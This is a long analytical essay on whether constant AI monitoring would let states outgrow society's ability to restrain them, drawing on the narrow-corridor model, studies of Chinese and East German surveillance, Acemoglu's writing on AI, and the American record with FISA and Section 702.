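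## Would constant AI monitoring end society's ability to keep up with the state?

Someone has to be able to make the government shut down a monitoring system, whoever builds it. Acemoglu and Robinson think society keeps this power only by growing stronger as the state does, in a race they call the Red Queen effect. Constant monitoring could stop society from keeping up. It would let the state see far more of society than people could see of the state. The police could find the organizers of a protest before it happened, and people who felt watched might stop reading, talking and joining groups. Software could also replace officials and soldiers who might have refused an order.

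The formal model helps show what each of these would do. In the earlier worked example, 6.5 stood for the effort needed to build strength and 0.1 for the rate at which strength wears away. Both sides grew as long as the gap between them was below about 0.4.

### Finding the organizers first

Protests depend heavily on a few people willing to start them. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators usually can't tell who these people are, because anyone who fears prison hides their opinions. Rulers therefore spend on welfare and public services to keep moderate citizens from joining the radicals. If surveillance shows the police who the radicals are, arresting them is cheaper than pleasing everyone else.

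Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different counties at different times. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and some areas had finished it by 2005. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. The second phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

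Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in counties that had the system with changes elsewhere over the same years. After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in counties with the system, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly. Once the cameras were working, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, when the average was 0.13.

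These are small numbers, because the database lists only about one and a half detentions per county in twelve years and surely misses many. Oddly, grain and oil crop harvests did worse in counties with new city cameras. Xu treats this as a sign that officials cut support for farming, but those counties may have been urbanizing faster. The result for arrests is more convincing, because the last and largest group of pilot counties had almost the same trend as the others before its cameras arrived. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already caught most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide. In either case, few arrests would not mean that people had become freer.

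The slower growth in welfare matters as much as the arrests. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rulers often made concessions because they needed people's cooperation or feared their resistance. A government that can identify its opponents has less reason to bargain.

In the formal model, arrests make society's strength wear away faster. In the earlier example, society began at 0.5 and the state at 0.6, and both grew to the maximum of 1. If monitoring raises society's rate of wear from 0.10 to 0.13 and nothing else changes, the gap between them widens by 0.03 per unit of time. Society grows to about 0.56 and then starts to shrink, and after ten units the gap reaches 0.4. Both sides then weaken, and society collapses. Nobody has estimated these numbers for a real country, but in the model a modest, steady loss is enough to stop society from keeping up with the state.

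Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition more directly. They picked out security agencies' contracts with facial-recognition firms from a database of almost 3 million government contracts, and combined them with data on 9,267 reported protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Prefectures, the level of government above counties, bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. They estimate that about 18 extra events led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

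It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the police buy the technology where they expect trouble. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used thunder and rain, which affect whether people protest on a given day, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. Where the police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies), weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools had no clear effect.

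This is good but not overwhelming evidence that facial recognition helps the police suppress unrest. The main estimate is only borderline statistically significant. The unrest figures come from news reports about a country that censors its news, and some of the contracts may have had little to do with facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI yet. The political scientist Minxin Pei likewise told Cheung (2024) that Chinese control depends less on facial recognition than on the Communist Party's network of people.

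Pei calls the Chinese approach "preventive repression", meaning that the state cracks down before something happens. It needs much the same abilities as Bostrom's preventive policing, but the two differ in which acts the state chooses to prevent.

Protest normally helps society in the Red Queen race, because people learn to organize and governments give way. In China, unrest led the police to buy technology that made later unrest less likely. These purchases also funded better technology. Firms that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

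These results don't transfer directly to a democracy, where the police could not imprison someone for organizing a lawful march but could look for other offences. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, point out that many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022 an American regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled through stop signs at empty crossroads, as human drivers often do. If AI recorded every such offence and officials chose which ones to pursue, they could find something against almost any organizer.

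### People who watch what they say

Monitoring can weaken society even if the police never arrest anyone. People who want to restrain a government have to read about what it is doing, find others who agree and risk joining them. Feeling watched makes all of this harder. In the model, this raises society's cost of building strength. If that cost rose from 6.5 to more than 10, society would shrink even when it was exactly as strong as the state, because the most it could gain would be less than the 0.1 it loses to wear.

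The best-known evidence from democracies is about Wikipedia. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government list, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers opened them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend to the months before the Snowden leaks of June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at the time of the leaks. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) reports an immediate fall in views of over 30 per cent, and describes a second analysis that Penney ran to check whether Wikipedia's overall traffic explained it. According to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the fall was even larger for the topics that survey respondents considered most private.

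Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* quotes Penney as saying that the decline might be permanent, but warns that many other things affect what people read. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, for example, could have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. Avoiding an article about dirty bombs is also very different from avoiding a political meeting. Still, reading the articles was legal, and many of the readers lived in countries with free courts and newspapers, so if Penney is right, legal protection did not stop them from censoring themselves.

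In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied how long such effects can last by looking at the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. About one in a hundred East Germans was an informer in the 1980s. Most kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Each Stasi district office supervised the recruitment of informers in its own territory, but districts could not make laws, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border had the same laws but different numbers of informers. Lichter and colleagues compared people in these counties after Germany reunified.

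People in counties that the Stasi watched more heavily trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to intend to vote. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average density, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations. It also lowered income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. These effects were moderate, but they outlasted the Stasi. A government that introduced constant monitoring for an emergency and then really switched it off might still leave society weaker.

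In-person surveillance is an imperfect comparison for AI monitoring because it can involve people informing on their friends. Xu (2020) argues in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* that both kinds discourage people from taking part in civic life by making them fear punishment, but that digital surveillance does less damage to their trust in one another and in the government. A survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this.

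In the Red Queen race, distrust makes people demand controls on the state. Monitoring that kept people away from politics without making them distrustful would therefore weaken society and give it little warning. People do seem to react when they learn what is happening. In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), which combined a survey experiment with 50 interviews in China, people who received revealing information about digital control became much less supportive of it, especially when they felt that it targeted them personally. A government that wanted to keep its system would therefore have a reason to say little about it. Even people who stopped supporting the system might not organize against it, and those who learned the most about it might be the most afraid to act.

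### Officials who could refuse

Heavy surveillance did not stop the East German state from losing control of its people in 1989. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer in charge of passport checks at one of the crossings, faced a growing crowd and let it through without orders. A state that relies on people can lose their obedience when it most needs it, and this gives society some power inside the state.

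AI could reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. At the Stasi's ratio of one informer per hundred people, watching the whole world would take 82 million informers. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's Panopticon, 17,000 officers were enough to review every false alarm. The system would also need police to make arrests and engineers to run it, but far fewer people would be in a position to refuse to cooperate.

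In the model, constant AI monitoring moves strength from society to the state, so the gap between them grows by twice the amount moved. If society were at 0.6 and the state at 0.8, both would be growing. Moving 0.12 from society to the state would widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.44, and both would begin to decline.

There is some evidence that this is starting. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Xu predicts that dictators will also need soldiers less, because they can stop protests before they would have to send in the army, and that this would reduce the risk of a military coup. Xu did not test this prediction.

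There are two reasons not to worry too much about losing officials who might refuse orders. Human officials are not a reliable safeguard, and Eichmann's colleagues mostly did as he asked. Obedient software would also help an elected government carry out what voters chose, without officials quietly obstructing it. But this benefit depends on who gives the orders, and the loss of human refusal would matter most when those people were at their worst.

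Software also still depends on people. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which AI identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the tax department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for them. More monitoring strengthens a state only if someone acts on what it finds, which is one reason Pei's emphasis on human networks is plausible.

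### Who can see whom

A government can act only on what it can observe, which is why states keep registers of births, land and income. The political scientist James C. Scott called this making society "legible". Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make society far more legible, since software could analyse camera feeds continuously, rather than leaving police to review them after a crime. Beraja and colleagues cite a contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province, China, ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

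The public would not automatically learn more about the state in return. The formal model cannot represent this problem, because each side in it always knows how strong the other is. Real societies have to notice that the state has grown stronger before they respond, and a monitoring system is easier to overlook than a new tax, which everyone has to pay. Suppose the two sides started equal and the state gained 0.05 per unit of time, as at the start of the earlier example. If society noticed nothing and stood still, the gap would be 0.4 after eight units.

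Better monitoring can also make a state more accountable if it is used on officials. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) series, the economist Samuel Hammond describes research on the American government between 1817 and 1905. The federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraph lines reached new places, and the researchers think this was partly because politicians could now monitor distant officials. But this benefited politicians, and the public would need its own way to check on an AI system.

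This problem depends more on design than the others do. A government could publish what its system looks for and how often it flags people, but people might still fear being watched however well the system was run. Replacing officials with software is hard to avoid, because constant monitoring would be unaffordable without it.

### Falling out of either side of the corridor

Bullock and colleagues think that advanced AI could push a free society out of the corridor in either direction. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

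One argument is that free institutions depended on particular technologies. Printing helped states keep records and govern from the centre. Later, factories brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress, and governments responded with welfare and collective bargaining. A technology that changed the balance between state and society again could undo these arrangements. If AI replaced many workers, for example, strikes would lose much of their force.

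Bullock and colleagues trace how AI could push a state towards despotism at three levels of government. For single decisions, AI would be cheaper and often better than officials, so good administration would seem to require using it. Agencies would then shift judgement from many local officials to one central system, giving great power to whoever controlled it. Finally, citizens might rely on AI to express their views to the government, and anyone who could manipulate the AI could distort the views that reached the government. All this could happen without anyone wanting a dictatorship, because each step can look like an improvement.

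Some steps toward constant AI monitoring would be improvements. The IRS has audited poor families heavily, partly because its software could handle only simple returns. Better AI could consider a family's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

AI might instead spread faster among individuals, companies and criminals than within the government. People could use it to invent false identities or build financial structures too complex for any inspector to understand. Billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any regulator could follow. Some groups might use AI to disrupt elections or coordinate an insurgency. The state would lose its ability to govern, and people would eventually stop expecting it to.

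To stay between these dangers, Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy, human oversight of automated decisions, new ways for citizens to take part, and experiments with institutions before they are urgently needed. The advice is reasonable but general. They describe possible outcomes without estimating which is more likely, so almost any outcome would fit their argument. Their argument also allows that a state could watch its citizens closely and still be too weak to control its largest AI companies, a combination that is hard to see in the picture of a corridor.

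Hammond, one of the three, had already described how a state might fail to adapt. He argues that constitutional limits would push extreme monitoring into private hands rather than stop it. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, would limit the government's use of it. But an employer could secretly analyse a recording of an employee's face, and laws against forcing workers to take lie-detector tests would be very hard to enforce.

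The next essay, also from the Foundation for American Innovation, follows this path to the 2040s. Regulators cannot keep track of the economy, and courts receive so many lawsuits filed with AI's help that they send disputes to private arbitration. Neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras to facial recognition. By then, cities that are run like companies scan every vehicle that enters, and few people travel outside secure zones. Hammond cites the taxi trade as a precedent. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years, as ride-sharing companies replaced public rules with their own ratings and tracking.

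Hammond calls this informed speculation, and one industry is weak evidence for predicting the decline of a state. It is still a useful reminder that a weak government would not necessarily leave people unwatched. Private monitoring might be easier to escape, since a person can leave a job or a gated community, but that would help little if every employer and neighbourhood used the same system. Private monitoring would also do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. Hammond's story ends with engineers in a private city about to switch on a superintelligent system, and no institution is strong enough to stop them.

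Hammond thinks governments that saw AI as a threat to their authority would be tempted to impose totalitarian controls. A country might therefore leave the corridor on one side and end up on the other.

### What could citizens do with AI?

Citizens, journalists and courts will have AI too, so monitoring need not leave society behind. An AI assistant could read a thousand-page surveillance bill for someone with one free evening, or help a small newspaper search records that once needed a team of reporters. It could also help people challenge decisions they would otherwise have accepted. If this made it easier for society to build strength, it would work against the effect of self-censorship in the model. In the earlier example, society collapsed when wear rose from 0.10 to 0.13. Cutting society's cost from 6.5 to 5 would more than cancel that rise, as long as state and society stayed fairly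 close in strength.

Earlier technology offers some support for this. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies finding that the internet and social media helped protest movements in a range of countries. But the advantage did not always last. Hammond describes how China's leaders studied the uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia and then invested more in controlling the internet. Xu notes that two decades of the internet had not brought the widespread collapse of dictatorships that many had hoped for.

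There is much less evidence about how AI could help citizens than about how it could help the state. Bullock and colleagues discuss experiments in which language models predict how individuals would vote. One group of researchers found the models fairly consistent on simple ballots. A person's AI could perhaps respond to every public consultation, giving voters more say between elections. Nobody has shown that this makes a government behave better, and people would have to trust whoever trained the AI.

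Privacy tools, such as encryption and software that disguises a person's activity, can protect dissidents from ordinary surveillance, and Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" between people who hide and governments trying to watch them. But these tools would be of little use against Bostrom's full Panopticon, and where they did work, they would also hide someone making a pathogen. Where monitoring is needed to prevent a catastrophe, citizens would therefore have to keep up with the state by making it more visible rather than by hiding from it.

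To keep up with the state, society needs information as well as capable AI. A journalist and a police force might use equally capable AI, but the police would have the faces of 30 million people to analyse and the journalist would have only what the police chose to release. Courts, unlike newspapers, could order the police to release more. AI could help courts get through more cases, but if Hammond is right about the flood of lawsuits, it would also bring them more. Private arbitrators could not easily replace courts here, because a government agency would have little reason to accept their rulings.

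The most concrete success Bullock and colleagues describe is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users attach corrections to posts, and the system promotes a note when people from different political camps find it helpful. Anyone can inspect the algorithm. Community Notes lets a large, divided public check claims together without giving one official the final say, and a similar method might help citizens review a monitoring agency's decisions. But posts on X are public, and the agency's decisions would be secret unless a law required it to disclose them.

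## What has Acemoglu written about AI, surveillance and democratic control?

Bullock, Hammond and Krier applied the narrow corridor to AI, and so has Acemoglu himself. He agrees that current AI tends to strengthen governments and companies against everyone else, but he doesn't think it has to. In his account, people with power have chosen to develop AI for surveillance and for replacing workers, and a well-organized society could make them choose differently.

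### A forecast that he rejected

Acemoglu and Robinson thought China's growing control over the internet and the media made Yuval Noah Harari's forecast of "digital dictatorships" plausible, but they rejected it for the world as a whole because countries respond to the same shock in different ways. Costa Rica and Guatemala developed very different kinds of state as world trade grew in the nineteenth century, and so did the Soviet republics after the Soviet Union collapsed. The results depended on the balance between state and society when the shock came.

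By this reasoning, AI would make a despotic state more despotic, but a country where state and society are in balance could stay free. However, a monitoring system changes that balance much more directly than foreign trade does, so a country that had stayed in the corridor through every earlier shock might still leave it.

Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the United States gives another reason for caution. The founders kept the federal state weak, partly to reassure slaveholders and people who feared despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this uneven development later let the state's power grow without proper oversight in some areas, including national security. A system for preventing catastrophes would probably fall under national security too.

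### The direction of technology as a choice

Acemoglu set out his worries about AI in two 2021 essays. "Harms of AI", the more technical one, describes how AI could damage competition, privacy, work and democracy. He admits there is no conclusive evidence that these harms are imminent or large, but he wants people to understand them early because they may be impossible to reverse later. Bostrom gives much the same reason for preparing for a black ball.

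Acemoglu also wrote the lead essay in *Redesigning AI*, a Boston Review forum that included responses and his final reply. MIT Sloan, which published an excerpt, reports that he thinks government involvement, changing norms and democratic oversight could put AI on a better path. He also disputes that the market will find the best path by itself. A company that automates a job counts the wages it saves, but not the harm to the worker or the town. And once most researchers and investors commit to one approach, a better one may never get enough money to catch up.

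Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson extended the argument to a thousand years of history in *Power and Progress* (2023). In Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), he said there are excellent reasons to expect technological progress to benefit everybody, but that those reasons don't make it true. The book's examples of surveillance include Pegasus, spyware that an Israeli company sold to governments for catching terrorists and criminals. Some governments used it against journalists and political opponents.

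### How surveillance and automation weaken society

Acemoglu argues that workers won political rights and better pay partly because employers and governments needed their cooperation. Automation reduces that need, which makes it easier for the powerful to ignore people who organize. Surveillance also makes organizing harder.

AI can also shift power within a workplace. Suppose an employee who slacks off saves effort worth $10 a day but has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fired. To deter slacking, the job has to pay at least $40 a day more than the employee could earn elsewhere, since a one-in-four chance of losing $40 costs $10 on average. If cameras raise the chance of detection to one in two, $20 is enough. The employer gains $20 a day at the worker's expense, and output stays the same. The employer would pay almost $20 a day for the cameras, all of it wasted from society's point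 of view. Acemoglu expects companies to buy too much monitoring for this reason.

Monitoring that prevented a catastrophe would be different, because it would produce something valuable. But a government might still monitor people more than it needed to for that purpose, since monitoring would also give it more power.

Acemoglu's formal work explains why people may give up their data too cheaply. In a presentation at the Bank for International Settlements, Acemoglu (2021) described a model he built with Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which one person's data reveal something about others. Suppose a platform would gain $100 from knowing everything about each of two people, who value their privacy at $50 and $300. If either person's data reveal 90 per cent of what the platform wants to know about the other, each has only the last 10 per cent left to protect once the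 other has sold. The platform can then buy both sets of data for $5 and $30. It gains $200, while the two people lose privacy worth $350 and receive $35. A later model by the same four economists deals with manipulation. A platform with data on many customers can learn which products look better than they are and how long buyers take to find out. If buyers discover the flaws quickly, the data mostly help them, but if the flaws stay hidden for long, the platform can profit by steering buyers towards bad products.

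The first model weakens the case for protecting privacy by giving people rights over their own data. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2022), discussing Acemoglu's work, argued that machine learning mainly uses data to find relationships between people's characteristics, so individual property rights cannot prevent the harm and only democratic governance can. The same applies to Bostrom's Panopticon, where someone who refused to wear a freedom tag would still be recorded by the tags of everyone they met.

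### What he would do about it

Acemoglu and Johnson think redirecting technology requires a different public story about progress, organizations that can stand up to large companies, and new policies. They don't expect the policies to work without the other two. *The Narrow Corridor* similarly argues that a constitution is unlikely to work without a mobilized society.

Their best-known policy is a tax on digital advertising. In 2024 they proposed a rate of 50 per cent on annual revenue above $500 million, so a platform with $10 billion in advertising revenue would pay $4.75 billion. The tax would make collecting data and holding people's attention less profitable, and would help subscription services compete. They also want people to have more control over their data, perhaps through "data unions" that bargain for many users at once. These would partly solve the problem in the model, because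 a union could stop its members from undercutting one another.

Other proposals are about work. Acemoglu has estimated that the American tax system taxes labour at roughly 25 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. If a worker and a machine each cost $100 before tax for the same task, the employer would pay $125 for the worker and $105 for the machine, and would save money by automating even if the machine cost up to 19 per cent more than the worker before tax. Acemoglu and Johnson want to even out these taxes, fund technology that makes workers more useful, break up the largest technology companies, and strengthen organized labour so that workers have a say in what employers install.

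Most of these remedies act on companies. A tax on advertising might reduce the personal data that a government could buy or demand, but it wouldn't stop the police from installing their own cameras. Support for unions is closest to what the corridor theory requires, since an organization that can strike against an employer can also resist a government.

In other work, Acemoglu has paid more attention to governments. In written testimony for a US Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) warned that AI changes who controls information and how they can manipulate it, and said this was a risk to national security as well as democracy. In his 2024 speech to the Atlantic Council, he said that AI helps despotic states suppress discontent, and noted that exports of Chinese surveillance technology were growing. He also thought AI was hurting democracies by spreading misinformation and by concentrating the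 gains from growth, which makes people less willing to support democratic government.

In the speech, he advised making democracies perform better, strengthening civil society's commitment to free speech, and correcting what he called an error of "technocracy". By this he meant that many people believe a small group of experts, allied with economic and political elites, makes the real decisions. He wanted experts to work within institutions that respond to the public, not to be sidelined. A monitoring agency would depend on technical experts and secret information, so it could easily become the kind of institution he blames for the loss of trust.

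In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026), Acemoglu argues that liberal democracy lost support when it stopped delivering shared prosperity and let an educated elite detach itself from everyone else. He told Fortune in August that he did not think liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable (Lichtenberg, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026).

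He also worries more than before about the centralization of AI. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), recorded in July, he said that large language models encourage centralization because their makers try to gather all the data into one model that does everything. He would prefer many specialized models trained on high-quality data. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, objected that open-source models were not far behind the best proprietary ones, so the market would stay competitive. Acemoglu put the chance of that at about 30 per cent, a figure he said he was making up, and pointed out that investors value the leading companies as if a few winners would take most of the market.

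### Critics of his views on AI

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington, objects in *AI* that policymakers cannot know which technologies to encourage. Acemoglu calls technology "so-so" when it replaces workers without raising productivity much. EIG argues that today's so-so technology may lead to another that creates a lot of work, and that funding research is very different from micromanaging the direction of innovation.

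Acemoglu told Cowen that he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI was "pro-worker" and ban the rest. He wants to change the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. This mostly answers the think tank's objection, but it makes his programme less definite. A respondent in the Boston Review forum had already complained that he had no plan for what to do if AI could not be redirected. The same respondent thought he had neglected social justice, citing a New Zealand passport system that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his eyes as closed. Such errors would matter even more in a monitoring system, because the false alarms could mostly affect a minority.

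In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans praised *Power and Progress* for explaining how political institutions and persuasion shape who gains from technology, but thought it was wrong about AI. The economics blogger Noah Smith, a longtime critic, says he has been "yelling about Acemoglu for literally a decade".

The Economist quoted Smith in "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing", published on 17 August 2026. Much of the article is about a 2001 paper by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, which used death rates among European settlers to argue that institutions cause prosperity. Critics have long disputed the quality of those data. The dispute is a reason for caution about Acemoglu's broader claims about institutions, but his arguments about AI don't depend on the data.

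Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would profitably take on, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. The result depends heavily on these inputs. If AI took on 20 per cent of the work and saved 30 per cent, the gain would be 6 per cent. The Economist found his AI forecasts too pessimistic.

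According to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026), Acemoglu's estimate was still roughly 0.55 per cent in June 2026. A month later he told Cowen that he would revise his numbers upward because models had advanced faster than he expected, but not radically, because applications had spread slowly. Cowen expected AI to add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth each year. Over a decade that would be about 5 per cent, almost eight times Acemoglu's original estimate.

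In *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, the political economist Ibrahim Ozturk accepts that the estimate may be much too low, but argues that faster progress makes Acemoglu's political concerns more important. That argument is right, because it would matter much less who controlled AI if it were only a minor convenience.

Ozturk also answers the charge that *Power and Progress* is too gloomy. The Economist pointed out that technology has made the average person vastly richer than before the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson don't deny this, but argue that the gains did not spread by themselves. Ozturk adds that the early factories brought child labour and unsafe cities, and that most people needed unions, public health measures and the vote before they benefited. The Economist called pro-worker AI attractive but obvious, and Ozturk asks why, in that case, tax systems so often favour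 automation.

The Economist's best question was who counts as the "we" that should steer AI. Ozturk concedes that governments can be captured, that regulators may lack expertise, and that unions don't represent everyone. He replies that executives and investors are already steering AI. This is a good reason to want public control, but it doesn't explain how a divided public would exercise it. Dixit made a similar complaint about "society" in *The Narrow Corridor*.

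Other defenders thought the article was politically motivated. The Dhaka Courier said that Acemoglu had restated his programme in the journal Nature on 21 August, and that the attack on his scholarship served to weaken the case for AI that helps workers. The socialist magazine Jacobin also defended him in *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), but called his proposals "all too vague".

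### Does he address Bostrom's problem?

In the works described here, Acemoglu does not discuss whether society could control surveillance broad enough to prevent a catastrophe. A section of *Power and Progress* applies Bostrom's parable of a superintelligent machine that turns everything into paper clips to social media companies that pursue users' attention regardless of the consequences. The section doesn't discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis.

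Acemoglu has written mostly sceptically about catastrophic AI risk. In "The AI we should fear is already here", a Washington Post article of July 2021, he told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence and deal with the harm that AI was already doing to jobs and democracy. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that present problems are no evidence against future ones, though he agreed that China's surveillance of the Uyghurs was extremely bad. Acemoglu wrote "Harms of AI" because he thought some harms were hard to reverse once they arrived, and that reason supports Alexander's side.

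In "The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong" (Project Syndicate, 2024), Acemoglu argued that the debate treated AI systems too much like people with values of their own, when what mattered was who controlled them, with what aims and under what rules. No amount of research on car safety, he wrote, would have stopped the man who drove a car into a crowd in Charlottesville in 2017. This is close to Bostrom's worry about the apocalyptic residual. But Acemoglu concluded that society should regulate the people who control AI, and did not discuss a technology so widely available that almost anyone could use it to cause harm.

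His most relevant formal work is "Regulating Transformative Technologies", written with Todd Lensman. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and some industries cannot stop using it once they have adopted it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology probably is. Suppose the chance that it is dangerous is 20 per cent, and a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 8 per cent. Society should therefore adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Without regulation, companies would adopt it too fast because they would not pay for all the damage. If the damage grows with the technology's power, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

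This advice is useful for technologies that a regulator can hold back, such as AI that runs a power grid. It would not help with a recipe for mass destruction that anyone could follow, because a regulator could not make people adopt it gradually. Ten years without a disaster would also be little evidence about a weapon that nobody had invented yet.

Some of Acemoglu's remedies could make Bostrom's problem worse. Acemoglu wants AI to be less centralized, with many specialized models instead of a few general ones, because concentrated power endangers liberty. But a specialized biology model available to thousands of people could be the kind of tool Bostrom fears. Keeping such a model in a few closely monitored laboratories would reduce that danger but give more power to the laboratories and those monitoring them. Acemoglu told Cowen that people need protection from anyone much more powerful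 than they are, and that they can get it only by acting together. He admitted that he had no perfect answer for cases where this protection conflicts with the freedom to be left alone.

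## Have surveillance powers been kept under control in practice?

In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson use American security agencies as an example of state power that outgrew society's control. They object to "the secret and unmonitored ways" in which the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, organized their additional work, but not to the agencies taking it on.

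If secrecy was the main problem, exposure should have largely solved it. Journalists, leakers and investigators have exposed American surveillance several times since the 1970s, so the country's record is a good test of whether a strong society can rein in an existing system.

### From telegrams to phone records

From the Second World War until the 1970s, Western Union and two other companies secretly gave the US government copies of international telegrams. The FBI spied on civil rights and antiwar groups, and the CIA, which was supposed to work abroad, infiltrated organizations at home. In December 1974 the New York Times exposed the CIA's domestic spying. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated for over a year and concluded that intelligence agencies had made excessive inquiries into "virtually every element of our society". In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence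 Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a special court to issue warrants for wiretapping spies and other foreign agents inside the United States.

The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2013 it refused 12 of 35,333 applications, or about one in 2,900. This count understates the court's scrutiny because it leaves out applications that the government changed after a judge objected. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives a recent example. In February 2025 the court refused a plan to use foreign surveillance against drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information well enough. It approved the plan in April, after the agencies tightened the rules.

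After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA monitor some Americans' international calls and emails without court warrants. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. A federal judge ruled the programme illegal, but an appeals court threw the case out because the people suing could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. The exposure led Congress to change the law in 2008, mainly by legalising much of what the agency had been doing.

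The NSA was also collecting records of almost every American phone call, showing who called whom and when. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but could not say so in public. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' records every day.

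The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended this bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to ask for those connected to particular targets, though it still received over 534 million records in 2017. The act also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. The NSA shut down the phone programme in 2019. The programme had never stopped a terrorist attack, and the NSA had repeatedly received records it was not entitled to.

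The programme that caused the greatest outrage ended six years after Snowden's leak, largely because it was useless. That is poor evidence that society could switch off a system that worked, or that people believed worked. Monitoring that could prevent a catastrophe would be much harder to give up.

### What the FBI did with Section 702

The most important power in the 2008 law is Section 702, which lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves the general rules once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves. There were 349,823 targets in 2025.

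When an American writes to a target, those messages end up in the database too. The government would need a warrant to wiretap that American directly, but the FBI can search the database for the same person's messages without one. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends this by comparing the messages to tax returns. An FBI agent who suspects someone of tax fraud can read the returns that person has already filed, because the government lawfully has them. One weakness of the comparison is that people know they are sending the government their tax returns, but don't know when someone they write to is a target.

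The FBI abused the power for years. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), Justice Department reviewers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016, many by agents who fundamentally misunderstood the rules. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as agents followed them, violated the law and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its software and training in 2019, but violations continued through 2020 and 2021. *FISA Section 702* (2026), a summary by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, lists searches for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

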